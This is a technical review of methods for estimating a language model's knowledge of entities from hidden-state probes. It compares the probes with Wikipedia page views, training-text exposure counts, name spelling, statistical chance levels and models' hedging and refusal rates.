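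The probe missed the fall in accuracy because, in LLaMA 2 7B, it reads only layers 23 to 25 at the name's last token, so problems in later layers can't affect its score. It estimates what information about an entity is available at that depth, which predicts the model's answers only if the later layers still work as they did when the labels were made. After fine-tuning, the scores for the 85 selected entities were about twice the actual accuracy. A developer who fine-tunes a model should therefore measure accuracy again on a sample of entities before relying on an old probe.

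Models can also fail to express stored facts without being disrupted in this way. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can usually produce it when given the about 100 words that precede it in the original passage. They count it as known if the model can usually answer each of four questions about it. Two of the questions reverse the fact, for example by asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played their first gig. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them when they answered without reasoning first.

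The rule widens this gap somewhat, since success on either of two tasks counts as encoding, while a single failure out of four counts against knowing. But the same rule applies to well-known and obscure subjects, so comparing them is still informative. In the strongest models, obscure facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be encoded than popular ones, while the difference in recall often exceeded 25 points. When the models reasoned first, they recalled 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly. A low accuracy label for an obscure entity may therefore mean that the model has the facts but can't easily recall them. The label also depends on whether the model reasons before answering, so a probe trained on answers given without reasoning would probably underestimate the accuracy of a model that reasons.

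### Familiar names and wrong facts

A more common problem is that a model can recognise an entity clearly and still get its facts wrong. In Brzezinka's first Bielik study, a probe separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly even in the 1.5B model. Under strict grading, that model gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes, while the 11B model did so for 19. The probe can't predict this improvement because its reading is already near the maximum in the smallest model.

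The near-perfect AUROC shows that a small model can have a clear internal signal that it recognises an athlete and still invent the athlete's achievements. Because famous and invented names are easy to tell apart, the AUROC could be this high even if familiarity keeps growing beyond 1.5 billion parameters.

Brzezinka then looked only at the famous athletes and tried to separate those the model answered correctly from those it got wrong, using the lenient grading scheme and three cut-offs for how many of five sampled answers had to be right. In the eight combinations of model and cut-off with at least eight athletes in each group, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.93. The highest came from the 11B model, in a comparison of 33 athletes for whom all five answers were correct with 9 for whom at least one was wrong. In the 1.5B model's most balanced comparison, 23 athletes against 19, the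 probe did worse than one trained on shuffled labels (0.58 compared with 0.68).

The concentration measures reached 0.68 to 0.78 in the same eight combinations. Choosing the best layer can produce figures around 0.70 from shuffled labels even with twice as many names, so most of these results could be due to chance. A sample of 42 athletes is too small to rule out a usable signal for factual accuracy, but the results suggest that any such signal is much weaker than the one for familiarity.

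Brzezinka also tried semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. It detected factual errors with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. Brzezinka presents this as a success on the task where concentration fails, but the comparison isn't equal, because the semantic entropy result covers all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones. A measure of familiarity alone would do well on that set, since the model gets nearly everything wrong about the unfamiliar names. Agreement between answers also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Semantic entropy for famous athletes fell from 0.91 in the smallest model to 0.26 in the largest, but some of the consistent answers from a larger model still contain an invented detail.

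### Errors built on real associations

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* explains why errors about familiar entities are so hard to detect. It divides wrong answers into two types. An unassociated error has little to do with the entity, such as "Portland" as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, about whom the model knows nothing. An associated error draws on something the model learned about the entity. For example, a model may answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together in its training text. The paper mistakenly gives Obama having studied in Chicago as an example of a correct answer. He taught there and studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

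The components that recall facts can produce wrong answers associated with the subject even when they work normally. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes attention heads that extract the same attributes of a subject whatever the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of these heads still promotes "basketball". Other heads respond to the relation and promote many possible answers, such as countries, largely regardless of the subject. The model adds these contributions together, which usually favours the right answer because it fits both the subject and the relation. The same process can favour "Chicago" as Obama's city of birth, because Chicago is a city and has strong links to Obama.

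*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* tested LLaMA 3 8B and a Mistral model on 12,293 questions built from Wikidata. To sort the errors into the two types, it blocked attention to the entity's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. It labelled an error as associated if the change exceeded the average change for correct answers. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

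The model retrieves information in much the same way for associated errors as for correct answers, so associated errors look like knowledge internally. In LLaMA, the hidden states at the name had about the same average magnitude for both, but were about 5% smaller in the middle layers for unassociated errors. The name also contributed strongly to the end of the prompt through attention in both cases, but much less for unassociated errors.

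The labelling rule guarantees part of this similarity, because it selects errors that depend on the name at least as much as an average correct answer does. The researchers therefore corrupted the hidden states at the name and at the end of the prompt, two changes the rule doesn't use. Both affected associated errors and correct answers similarly. The boundary between associated and unassociated errors is still somewhat arbitrary, since many correct answers fall below the same threshold and would have counted as unassociated if they had been wrong.

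The researchers also trained a KEEN-style probe on the entity's hidden state to separate correct answers from each type of error. These are the AUROCs, along with those for a probe at the end of the prompt:

| Probe and model | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Entity's hidden state, LLaMA | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Entity's hidden state, Mistral | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Prompt end, LLaMA | 0.93 | 0.69 |
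| Prompt end, Mistral | 0.92 | 0.63 |

Reading the hidden state after the question helps only a little with associated errors, so a name probe's lack of access to the question doesn't fully explain its difficulty with them. Training the LLaMA probes on a mixture of both types of error lowered their AUROC on unassociated errors from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

How much this matters depends on which entities people ask about. The researchers split the entities into three groups by Wikipedia page views, and the lowest and highest groups gave these results for LLaMA:

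| Popularity | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| High | 52% | 14% | 34% |

For obscure entities, only about 1% of errors are associated, so a probe that detects whether the model is recalling anything about the entity would catch nearly all errors. For popular entities, the share is 29%. Assuming all correct answers draw on the entity, a perfect detector that accepted exactly the answers that do so would accept 14 wrong answers in every 66 (21%) for popular entities.

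### Predicting single facts

Even a perfect knowledge score couldn't identify which facts the model is missing. Pythia 12B answered 8 of 12 questions about George Washington correctly, a true accuracy of 0.67, but any of the 495 possible sets of four wrong answers would give the same accuracy. The score is also the same for every question about Washington, so its AUROC for separating the model's right answers about him from its wrong ones is exactly 0.5.

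For label noise, we assumed earlier that accuracy averages 0.45 across entities, with a standard deviation of 0.25. With these values, the variance of a single right-or-wrong result is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, and differences between entities account for 0.25² = 0.0625 of it. A perfect entity score would therefore explain only about 25% of the variation in whether individual answers are right.

Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, asked Gemma 2 2B about several attributes of football players, films, cities and songs. By their measure, the model knew some attributes but not others for 1,865 of 3,669 entities (51%). They trained linear probes to predict whether a model knew an attribute, using the hidden state at the end of unfinished statements such as "The director of the movie Inception is". By that point, the model has processed both the entity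 and the relation. On new statements, the probes' AUROC was 0.90 for both Gemma 2 models and 0.85 for Pythia 12B, but only 0.55 for Pythia 70M.

These figures overstate how well the probe would predict right and wrong answers. Tamoyan and colleagues label a fact as known if more of the tokens in the right answer rank among the model's top 500 predictions than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary, and as forgotten if the reverse is true. A model can easily give a wrong answer about a "known" fact, for example when the right answer ranks 300th. Facts whose answer tokens all rank between the two limits get neither label, and the model could make many plausible mistakes on these. The probe may also learn that some relations have easier answers than others.

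The probe was fairly robust to small changes in the prompt. Putting the name in quotation marks lowered its accuracy from 0.82 to about 0.80, and an unrelated sentence at the start lowered it to 0.79. But accuracy fell to 0.65 when other statements about the same entity came first. This is a serious weakness in conversations, where people often ask several questions about the same person.

A probe that predicts single answers may also rely on how hard the question is for any model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by predicting one model's correctness from the hidden states of another model reading the same question. The models were Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. On complete sets of factual questions, another model's hidden states worked about as well as the model's own for two of the three models, partly because the models got the same questions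 right or wrong about 80% of the time.

When Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions where the two models differed, a model's own hidden states gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The advantage was about 5% and grew through the layers, as we'd expect if it came from recalling facts. They found no such advantage for mathematics.

This subset puts the other model's hidden states at a disadvantage, because any sign in them that the other model knows the answer favors the wrong prediction. That can only happen if hidden states contain information about what a particular model knows, so the result is good evidence that they do, though the 5% figure may overstate how much this information adds. Both kinds of probe also did considerably worse on these questions than on the full sets.

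How much the hidden state adds also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt with classifiers that use only features of the question, such as its words, length and topic. For Qwen3 1.7B on a new set of 784 questions, the hidden state improved the accuracy of predicting correct answers by at most about 3 percentage points, which is within the noise. On obscure facts that predate the model's training cutoff, the probe scored 2.5 points lower than the question-only classifier. For Llama 3.2 3B on two established trivia sets, the hidden state added 21 to 25 points.

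The Llama model's larger size doesn't seem to be the reason, since the advantage differed by less than 2 points between Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 4B. It may instead be that Llama 3's developers trained it to decline questions it tended to answer confidently and incorrectly. If so, fact-level prediction may work well only in models whose training encouraged them to represent what they don't know.

*Token Knowledge* (Wang, Song and Ge, 2025) predicts, before the model generates anything, whether a specific token will appear in its answer. Training probes on intermediate states with a few dozen prompts raised the accuracy of this prediction from about 60% to over 90%. Adding the method to an existing technique for finding the limits of a model's knowledge improved that technique's results and cut its computing time by more than 90%.

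The method of Wang and colleagues is more specific than an entity score because it can test a particular answer to a particular question. However, it predicts what the model will write, not whether the answer is true. If a probe correctly predicts that the model will give Chicago as Obama's birthplace, someone must already know that the correct answer is Honolulu to detect the error. The method therefore works well for checking a model against a database of known facts. It helps less with a user's question when no reference answer is available, which is where a system would most need a warning about a missing fact.

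## Checking the estimate against popularity and against the form of the name

Language models generally answer more questions correctly about well-known entities, and anyone can look up how many people read an entity's Wikipedia page. To be worth training, a probe should therefore predict accuracy better than page views do. It should also do better than a classifier given only the letters of the name, because hidden states reflect the name's length, the language it comes from and whether it looks like a film title. A probe can use all of these without detecting any stored facts.

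### Page views as a rival to the probe

Gottesman and Geva used each entity's total Wikipedia page views as a baseline. In the six models, the correlation between page views and the share of questions answered correctly was 0.25 to 0.32, compared with 0.58 to 0.68 for KEEN's probe on hidden states. Page views therefore accounted for 6% to 10% of the variance in accuracy, and the probe for 34% to 46%. They conclude that popularity describes general trends but often fails to predict accuracy for individual entities.

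Raw page views make a weak baseline because they are extremely skewed. A few entities get thousands of times as many views as most others, and those few dominate a Pearson correlation. Here are five invented entities:

| Entity | Page views | Log (base 10) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 1,000 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Local politician | 10,000 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Novel | 100,000 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Film | 1,000,000 | 6 | 0.7 |
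| Singer | 10,000,000 | 7 | 0.6 |

Accuracy correlates with raw views at 0.50 and with log views at 0.93. On the raw scale, the village, the politician and the novel are almost at the same point, so the correlation depends mainly on the singer. Spearman correlation is 0.90 either way, because taking the log doesn't change the order. A fair baseline would therefore use log views or report Spearman correlation.

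Gottesman and Geva mention such a check in a footnote. They replaced raw page views with a thresholded log, following a pattern in Mallen and colleagues' results. For Vicuna 13B's biographies, this raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.65, close to KEEN's 0.66. The test set may have had only about 40 people, so a difference of 0.01 isn't meaningful. They write that KEEN stayed ahead in every other comparison but don't give the figures. Its lead over log page views at predicting answers to questions is therefore unknown, but is probably smaller than the gap of about 0.3 in their main results.

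Equal correlations also don't show that the probe and page views carry the same information. If we combine them in a linear regression, the share of variance explained is

$$R^2 = \frac{r_p^2 + r_v^2 - 2\,r_p\,r_v\,r_{pv}}{1 - r_{pv}^2}$$

where $r_p$ is the probe's correlation with accuracy, $r_v$ is that of log views, and $r_{pv}$ is the correlation between the two predictors. With 0.66 and 0.65 for the biographies, the combined correlation $R$ would be 0.76 if the predictors correlated at 0.5, but only 0.67 if they correlated at 0.9. Gottesman and Geva don't report that correlation, so we can't tell whether Vicuna's probe adds a lot to log views or almost nothing.

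The comparison is also uneven because the probe was trained on 2,223 labelled entities, while the page-view baseline used no training data. The probe can learn that questions about films are easier than questions about people, which page views don't show. A stronger baseline would be a small regression trained on the same entities, using log views, the type of entity and the relations in its questions. For now, the best evidence that KEEN measures more than popularity is the fine-tuning experiment, in which scores rose while page views stayed the same.

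### How closely familiarity follows page views

Brzezinka's second Polish study shows how a probe's score changes across the whole range of popularity. Its 1,200 real entities are spread evenly over ten popularity groups per domain. In each of 12 models, he trained a probe to separate the most-viewed 30% of real entities from invented names, then measured how closely the scores for all the real entities followed log page views. He scored each real entity with a probe that had not trained on it.

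The models include PLLuM, a family whose developers took existing models and continued training them on Polish text. These are the Spearman correlations with log page views, averaged over the four domains, for the probe and for the measures of concentrated activity:

| Model | Probe | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.351 | 0.367 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 0.431 | 0.434 |
| Bielik 7B | 0.441 | 0.405 |
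| Bielik 11B | 0.567 | 0.381 |
| PLLuM 4B | 0.294 | −0.002 |
| PLLuM 8B | 0.359 | 0.280 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.277 | 0.273 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.093 | 0.111 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.092 | 0.189 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.076 | 0.039 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.005 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.111 | 0.130 |

The page views are the same for every model, so the differences between rows must come from the models. Size explains little of the variation, since the smallest Bielik model follows popularity much more closely than a Qwen3 model nine times as large. Training on Polish text fits the differences far better, with an average of 0.39 for the Polish-adapted models and 0.07 for the others.

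Brzezinka also compared two PLLuM models with the models they were built from. The correlation rose from 0.193 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.359 in PLLuM 8B, and from 0.102 in Mistral-NeMo 12B to 0.277 in PLLuM 12B. The models in each pair share an architecture, so architecture can't explain the rise. Brzezinka credits only the continued training on Polish text, but the PLLuM models also had their own instruction tuning, which could account for some of the rise.

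The statistical test of the difference between Polish-adapted models and the rest is weaker evidence than the comparisons before and after Polish training. There are 792 ways to pick 7 of the 12 models, and the actual grouping gives the largest gap, so the p-value is 1/792, or 0.0013. But models in one family share training data and methods, as Brzezinka points out, so they aren't independent. If we pick two of the four families instead, there are only six ways to do it, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/6.

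If a probe's scores followed page views perfectly, the page views could replace them, so a high correlation doesn't make a probe better. More importantly, two models can give the same entity different scores because they learned from different text, and page views can't reflect that difference.

The training labels bias the scores somewhat towards popularity, because every real entity the probe trained on was among the most viewed. But probes trained the same way in Gemma-4 and Qwen3 hardly followed popularity, even though the probes in their largest models separated real from invented names well. A familiarity score should be lowest for the least-read pages, some of which had no views all year, so the nearly flat scores in Gemma-4 and Qwen3 suggest that their probes partly detect how the invented names were built.

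An earlier pilot on the 336 real entities of his first dataset gave a much higher average correlation of 0.75 across six models. That dataset has equal numbers of famous and obscure entities, which inflates rank correlations. If a score places every famous entity above every obscure one, the Spearman correlation is about

$$\rho = 0.75 + 0.25\,w$$

where $w$ is the average correlation within the two groups. A score that separated the groups perfectly but ordered the entities inside each at random would therefore also reach 0.75. Brzezinka reports that some of the relationship held among the famous entities alone, so the gap between the groups isn't the whole explanation, but it makes the pilot a poor guide to how gradual the signal is.

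### What familiarity adds to page views

Popularity strongly predicts accuracy in Bielik 11B, the model whose familiarity follows popularity most closely. On average, it answered correctly 6% of the time about the least-viewed tenth of entities and 68% of the time about the most-viewed tenth. Qwen3 14B was correct only 16% of the time even about the most-viewed tenth, and PLLuM 12B reached 43% there but did badly on the other entities. Each percentage is based on about 24 entities.

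Since familiarity and accuracy both rise with popularity in Bielik, they would correlate even if they had no other connection. Brzezinka therefore used a likelihood-ratio test to compare a regression that predicts errors from log page views and domain with one that also includes the familiarity score. Adding the score improved the fit by more than chance would explain for both Bielik 11B (p = 0.013) and Qwen3 14B (p < 0.001).

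This is the most direct evidence that an internal familiarity score contains something page views don't, but it has three weaknesses:

- The p-values don't show how much the predictions improved.
- Qwen3 14B answered mostly correctly about only 7 of the 240 real entities, far too few for a regression with several predictors to be reliable.
- The paper reports the test for two of the four models it graded. Gemma-4's labels are unusable for this purpose because the judge accepted most refusals as correct, but PLLuM 12B has no such problem.

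Page views are an imperfect measure of how often an entity appeared in a model's training data, so controlling for them removes only part of the effect of exposure. A familiarity score could improve the regression just by being another rough measure of exposure. The score would still be useful for predicting errors, but the improvement wouldn't show that it detects particular facts.

### Counting entities in the training text

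The best way to separate popularity from exposure is to count names in a model's training text, which is possible only if the developers publish it. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) did this for the OLMo 3 models, whose training text contains 7.4 trillion tokens, in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*. They sampled 5,000 each of people, places, organisations, artworks and products from Wikidata, and counted every occurrence of their names and unambiguous aliases. They kept the 200 entities of each type with the lowest counts and the 200 with the highest.

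Over all 2,000 entities, exposure and Wikipedia page views had an average Spearman correlation of 0.755. Mozafari and colleagues call exposure a good proxy for popularity on this basis. But their sample consists of the bottom 4% and the top 4% of each type, so the correlation depends mostly on the difference between two extreme groups, as in Brzezinka's pilot. Within the groups it was much lower:

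| Entities | Average | Lowest type | Highest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.755 | 0.688 (products) | 0.826 (places) |
| Lowest exposure | 0.101 | −0.022 (places) | 0.269 (products) |
| Highest exposure | 0.408 | 0.160 (artworks) | 0.701 (places) |

Page views therefore help distinguish a world-famous place from an obscure one, but they barely help predict which of two obscure places occurs more often in the training text. Some of the drop in correlation comes from the narrow range within each group. Counting errors also matter more for rare names. An entity can have one of the lowest counts because writers seldom use the exact name that Wikidata lists.

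Mozafari and colleagues then asked the models which of two entities was more popular and turned the choices into a ranking. The 32-billion-parameter model's ranking correlated with exposure at 0.795 overall, 0.509 in the high-exposure group and 0.308 in the low-exposure group. Each figure is higher than the corresponding correlation between exposure and page views. All the published correlations involve exposure, so they can't confirm the paper's broader claim that the models' judgments follow exposure more closely than they follow page views. They do show that a model carries some information about its training text that isn't available from Wikipedia traffic, and a probe could plausibly read it. Brzezinka also cites work by Merullo and colleagues from 2025 that connects linear representations to how often terms occur in the training text.

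Counting mentions of an entity by name is difficult because one name can refer to several entities and one entity can have several names. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) give the example of "Buffalo", which can mean a city, an animal or the Buffalo Bills football team. An article about the team may also call it "the Bills" or just "the team". The researchers trained small models on English Wikipedia and labeled which entity each mention refers to, using links, software that matches names to entities, and software that resolves phrases such as "the team".

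With these labels, over 97% of the passages they retrieved for an entity were about it, even for long lists of results. The figure was 84% for searches on the exact name and 27% for searches on all of an entity's aliases, ignoring capitalization. Exposure counts based on matching text therefore contain errors. This includes the counts of Mozafari and colleagues, though they removed ambiguous aliases to limit the errors.

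Gottesman and colleagues compared five possible predictors of whether their 1-billion-parameter model would answer a PopQA question correctly: the page views of the subject and of the answer, the number of passages that mention each, and the number that mention both. The last was the most strongly related to accuracy, including for models trained on text beyond Wikipedia. One of their 1-billion-parameter models answered 7.4% of all questions correctly but 66% of those whose subject and answer often occur together.

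This result agrees with Kandpal and colleagues' earlier finding about documents that mention both entities. It also shows the limits of any single count for an entity, because a person can be famous for sport while hardly any text names their mother. A passage count for each fact would make a very good research baseline, but it requires the training text and the right answer, and a system estimating its knowledge of a new name has neither.

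### Entities that occur once

If two entities occur equally often in the training text, exposure can't predict which one the model knows more about. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, studied the extreme case by picking entities whose names occur exactly once in the training text of OLMo 2, along with an equal number of very frequent ones. A language model wrote a multiple-choice question about each entity from a passage in the training text.

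| OLMo 2 model | Accuracy, frequent entities | Accuracy, entities seen once |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 86.5% | 53.6% |
| 13B | 87.7% | 60.9% |
| 32B | 92.2% | 68.2% |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. If the 7B model either knows an answer or guesses at random, an accuracy of 53.6% means it knows about 38% of the answers to questions about entities seen once. The true figure is probably lower, because a model can often rule out unlikely options without knowing anything about the entity. Some of these entities may also appear under other names, since Ye and colleagues counted only exact matches.

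Ye and colleagues also trained linear probes to separate questions the model answered correctly from those it got wrong. Separability was 82% to 84% for entities seen once, at least about as high as for frequent entities (72% to 83%). A different classifier, also based on the model's activations, did worse on entities seen once (76% to 79%) than on frequent ones (91% to 93%). Both results show that the hidden states contain information about accuracy that exposure can't provide, since all the entities in the first group were seen exactly once. Some of that information must concern how easy the question is, and a probe on the name alone couldn't use that part.

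The probe's 84% and the 7B model's accuracy of 54% measure different things. A probe can be good at predicting whether an answer will be wrong even if the right answer isn't anywhere in the hidden state. The gap between the two percentages therefore doesn't show that the model encodes rare facts but can't express them, as Ye and colleagues conclude. Calderon and colleagues' tests are better evidence for facts that a model has stored but can't recall.

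### Typical entities in recent models

Most tests of popularity use small or older models, though Calderon and colleagues' tests included GPT-5 and Gemini 3. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) tests 20 recent models on ordinary Wikipedia subjects instead of famous ones, but doesn't break down its main results by popularity. The models were tested on 500 articles from a random sample of 10,000, which left out very short and ambiguous ones. Half of the 10,000 articles have 311 words or fewer.

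Researchers asked each model to list everything it could about an entity, then checked its statements against Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages. They also measured the share of the sources' facts that each model listed. The sources supported 93% of GPT-5 Nano's statements, but it listed only 9% of the facts. Gemini 3 Flash listed the most facts, 35%, and 64% of its statements were supported. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each listed about a quarter of the facts, with 84% and 89% of their statements supported, respectively.

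These percentages can't be compared with accuracy on questions, because few people would ask about most of the roughly 110 facts per entity. The prompt also gave 50 to 100 or more facts as the expected number for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for less popular ones, so a model's estimate of an entity's popularity could affect how much it wrote.

Performance also varied by entity type. GPT-5.4 did best on events and worst on people, listing only 13.5% of the facts about people. It returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people and for at most 16 entities of any other type. Giordano and Razniewski suspect the model was deliberately cautious about people and didn't simply lack the knowledge. Page views alone don't capture this difference, which is another reason to include entity type in any baseline.

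### What the letters of a name give away

Famous and invented names can differ in ways unrelated to a particular model's training. An invented name may split into more tokens or combine letters in an unusual way. In his first study, Brzezinka measured how well token count alone separated famous from invented athletes. The AUROC was 0.68 for the two smaller Bielik models and 0.61 for the two larger ones, which split names differently. For writers and musicians, it was close to 0.5.

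Token count can't explain AUROCs of 0.95 and above, but other properties of invented names might contribute. Two further comparisons help to separate familiarity from the form of the name:

| Comparison of athletes | Token count | Concentration | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous and obscure, all real | 0.52 to 0.69 | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.998 to 1.000 |
| Obscure real and invented | 0.52 to 0.64 | 0.70 to 0.82 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

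Both measures separate famous from obscure athletes almost perfectly. Every name in this comparison is real, so the probe can't be relying on signs that a name is made up. This is good evidence that the probe detects familiarity, but it doesn't distinguish familiarity from popularity, because the two groups also differ in popularity.

The models know little or nothing about the obscure and the invented athletes, so a measure of familiarity alone should barely separate the two groups. The probe still separates them, with scores of 0.82 to 0.91. It may be detecting that the invented names are slightly unnatural, although some of the obscure athletes may also have appeared in a model's training data. Brzezinka treats the concentration results as an upper limit on how much the form of the name contributes. The same reasoning gives a higher limit for the probe, which can use many more details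 of the hidden state.

The second study used stricter controls. Token count separated real from invented names at about chance, with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.52 across all four domains. But a classifier trained on short runs of letters within the name still reached 0.786, compared with 0.859 to 0.934 for the probes on the same task. Most of the probes' improvement over chance (0.5) could therefore come from spelling.

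We can roughly estimate how well the probes would do without the spelling. Suppose that spelling and familiarity are independent signals with bell-shaped distributions, and that the probe combines them in the best way. With $z(\cdot)$ as the inverse of the normal distribution function, the squares add up:

$$z(\text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}})^2 = z(\text{AUROC}_{\text{spelling}})^2 + z(\text{AUROC}_{\text{familiarity}})^2$$

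Familiarity alone would then give an AUROC of about 0.90 in Bielik 11B and 0.77 in Qwen3 14B. The real values could be higher if the probes don't use all the spelling cues, or lower if they pick up patterns that the character classifier misses. Still, the estimate suggests that the form of the name matters much more in Qwen3 than in Bielik, which fits the nearly flat relationship between Qwen3's scores and page views.

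KEEN's training data contains no invented names, so its probe can't learn to detect them. The probe can still use clues in real names, though, and Gottesman and Geva didn't test a classifier on the letters alone. The closest substitute is their probe on the first three layers, whose correlations with accuracy (0.45 and 0.50) are well above those for raw page views.

Clues from the name are fine to use if the only goal is to predict accuracy. They become a problem when researchers treat the score as evidence of what the model has stored, or use the probe on names that follow different patterns from those in its training data. Training a character classifier on KEEN's accuracy labels would take very little compute and would show how much the hidden states add beyond the name's spelling.

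### Chance levels after picking the best layer

An AUROC of 0.5 is the right chance level only for a single measurement chosen in advance. Brzezinka's first study reports the best result over all layers, and for concentration also the better of two measures. It also flips any AUROC below 0.5 to lie above it. Selecting the best result and flipping both raise the AUROC that random data would produce.

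The size of the effect follows from the number of names. If a score is unrelated to the labels, the standard deviation of its AUROC is

$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_2 + 1}{12\,n_1 n_2}}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the groups. With 42 names in each, the standard deviation is 0.063. A single layer with no signal would therefore reach 0.62 or more about one time in 20, once values below 0.5 have been flipped. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the search covers 32 layers and two measures. If the 64 results were independent, the best of them would reach 0.71 or more one time in 20.

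When Brzezinka repeated the whole search on shuffled labels, the scores that chance reached one time in 20 were similar, at 0.70 to 0.72 for concentration and 0.72 to 0.74 for the probe. Shuffling the labels only once, as he does in some other comparisons, gave 0.62 to 0.64, which is too low a threshold.

The scores for separating famous from invented names are far above these levels. No shuffle came near them, and when Brzezinka chose the layer on half of the names and tested it on the other half, the probe still averaged 0.98 to 0.99. For obscure versus invented athletes, concentration in the 1.5-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.699, which is no better than the search can produce from shuffled labels, but the probe scored above the chance level in every model.

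Chance can more easily produce a high AUROC when groups are small or unequal. Brzezinka compared the 33 famous athletes that Bielik 11B described correctly with the 9 it got wrong. For groups of those sizes, the standard deviation of AUROC under chance is 0.11. If 50 layers and two measures gave 100 independent results, the best would exceed about 0.88 by chance one time in 20. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the true threshold is somewhat lower, but an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.8 from such a search is weak evidence.

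The problem mostly disappears with larger datasets. Across KEEN's 694 test entities, the correlation between accuracy and an unrelated score would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Even if Gottesman and Geva had searched all 32 layers of LLaMA 2 7B on the test set, the highest correlation arising by chance would exceed 0.12 only about one time in 20. They chose the layers in advance and found a correlation of 0.64.

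## Comparing the estimate with the model's own hedging and refusals

Page views and the letters of a name are checks from outside the model. The model's own wording offers another. If a model hedges or refuses more often about entities it knows little about, its knowledge scores for those entities should be low. To test this, researchers compare each entity's score with the share of questions about it on which the model hedges:

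$$\text{hedging}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is 1 if the answer to question $i$ contains a hedge and 0 otherwise. A model that hedges on two of five questions about a composer has a hedging share of 0.4 for that composer.

### Scores and hedging in Pythia and Vicuna

Gottesman and Geva compared KEEN scores with hedging in Pythia 12B and Vicuna 13B, using the version of KEEN that reads vocabulary projections. In both models, scores fell as the share of questions the model hedged on rose. The researchers take this as a sign that hedging may depend on features in the entity's hidden state, as the probe's scores do. They plot the trend without giving a correlation coefficient, so we can't compare its strength with the correlations between the probe's scores and accuracy.

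Part of the trend follows from how they labelled the answers, because a hedged reply normally counts as wrong. If $h$ is the share of hedged questions and $a$ is the accuracy on the rest, then

$$\text{accuracy} = (1 - h) \times a$$

as long as hedged replies never include the right answer. With $a$ fixed at 0.6, accuracy falls from 0.6 with no hedging to 0.3 when the model hedges on half the questions. A probe that predicts accuracy well should therefore give lower scores to entities that draw more hedges, even if the model's unhedged answers are equally good for all of them. The result does show that an entity's hidden state contains something that goes with hedging. To show that hedging goes with missing knowledge, the researchers would need to compare it with accuracy on the unhedged questions alone.

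The count of hedges is also rough. Gottesman and Geva picked out 12 phrases by reading model responses, and counted a response as hedged if it contained any of them. Some of the phrases, such as "I don't know", "I'm not sure" and "nobody knows", clearly express uncertainty, but others are requests such as "provide more context" and "clarify your question". Many entities in the dataset are films with titles like "Recovery" and "The Deep", so a model may ask for context because the title is ambiguous, even if it knows the film well.

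"Can anyone help me" and "could you help me" are even odder as signs of doubt. Pythia's developers trained it only to continue text, not to act as an assistant. People who post questions on forums often add a plea for help, so Pythia may be imitating such posts. People probably also post more questions about obscure subjects than about famous ones, so imitation could produce more "hedges" for obscure entities without the model assessing its own knowledge. The same phrases are harder to explain this way in Vicuna, which is a chatbot, so its result is more informative than Pythia's.

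### Models that almost never hold back

Other models almost never hedge or refuse, which leaves little to compare the estimate with. In his first study, Brzezinka collected 2,520 answers about athletes from the four Bielik models, five per model for each of 126 names. Two thirds of the names were obscure or invented. A language model sorted the answers into direct assertions, refusals and hedges, and found 2 refusals and 1 hedge. The other 99.88% were direct assertions. Both refusals came from the largest model, one about an obscure athlete and one about an invented one, and the hedge came from the 7B model. Yet probes separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly in all four models.

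Brzezinka had first searched the answers for six marker phrases. The only match was part of a song title, and the search missed both refusals. Phrase lists can work better when researchers check them. In the second study, Brzezinka used a longer list of Polish refusal phrases, and its results matched a language model's classifications of 4,800 answers 99% of the time.

The prompt may have discouraged caution, because it told the models to answer in one sentence. Brzezinka didn't test Bielik without that instruction or with an invitation to admit doubt. However, Google's Gemma-4-12B often refused under exactly the same prompts:

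| Athletes | Refused in all five answers, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Famous | 7 |
| Obscure | 28 |
| Fabricated | 24 |

The smaller Gemma-4 model had no athlete that it refused every time. The instruction therefore doesn't rule out refusals, though it could suppress them in a model that tends to refuse less.

The results were similar in the second study, which used entities from the whole range of popularity. Bielik 11B, Qwen3 14B and PLLuM 12B each produced 1,600 answers, including 400 about invented entities, and never refused. Gemma-4-12B refused to answer 44% of questions about real entities and 62% of those about invented ones.

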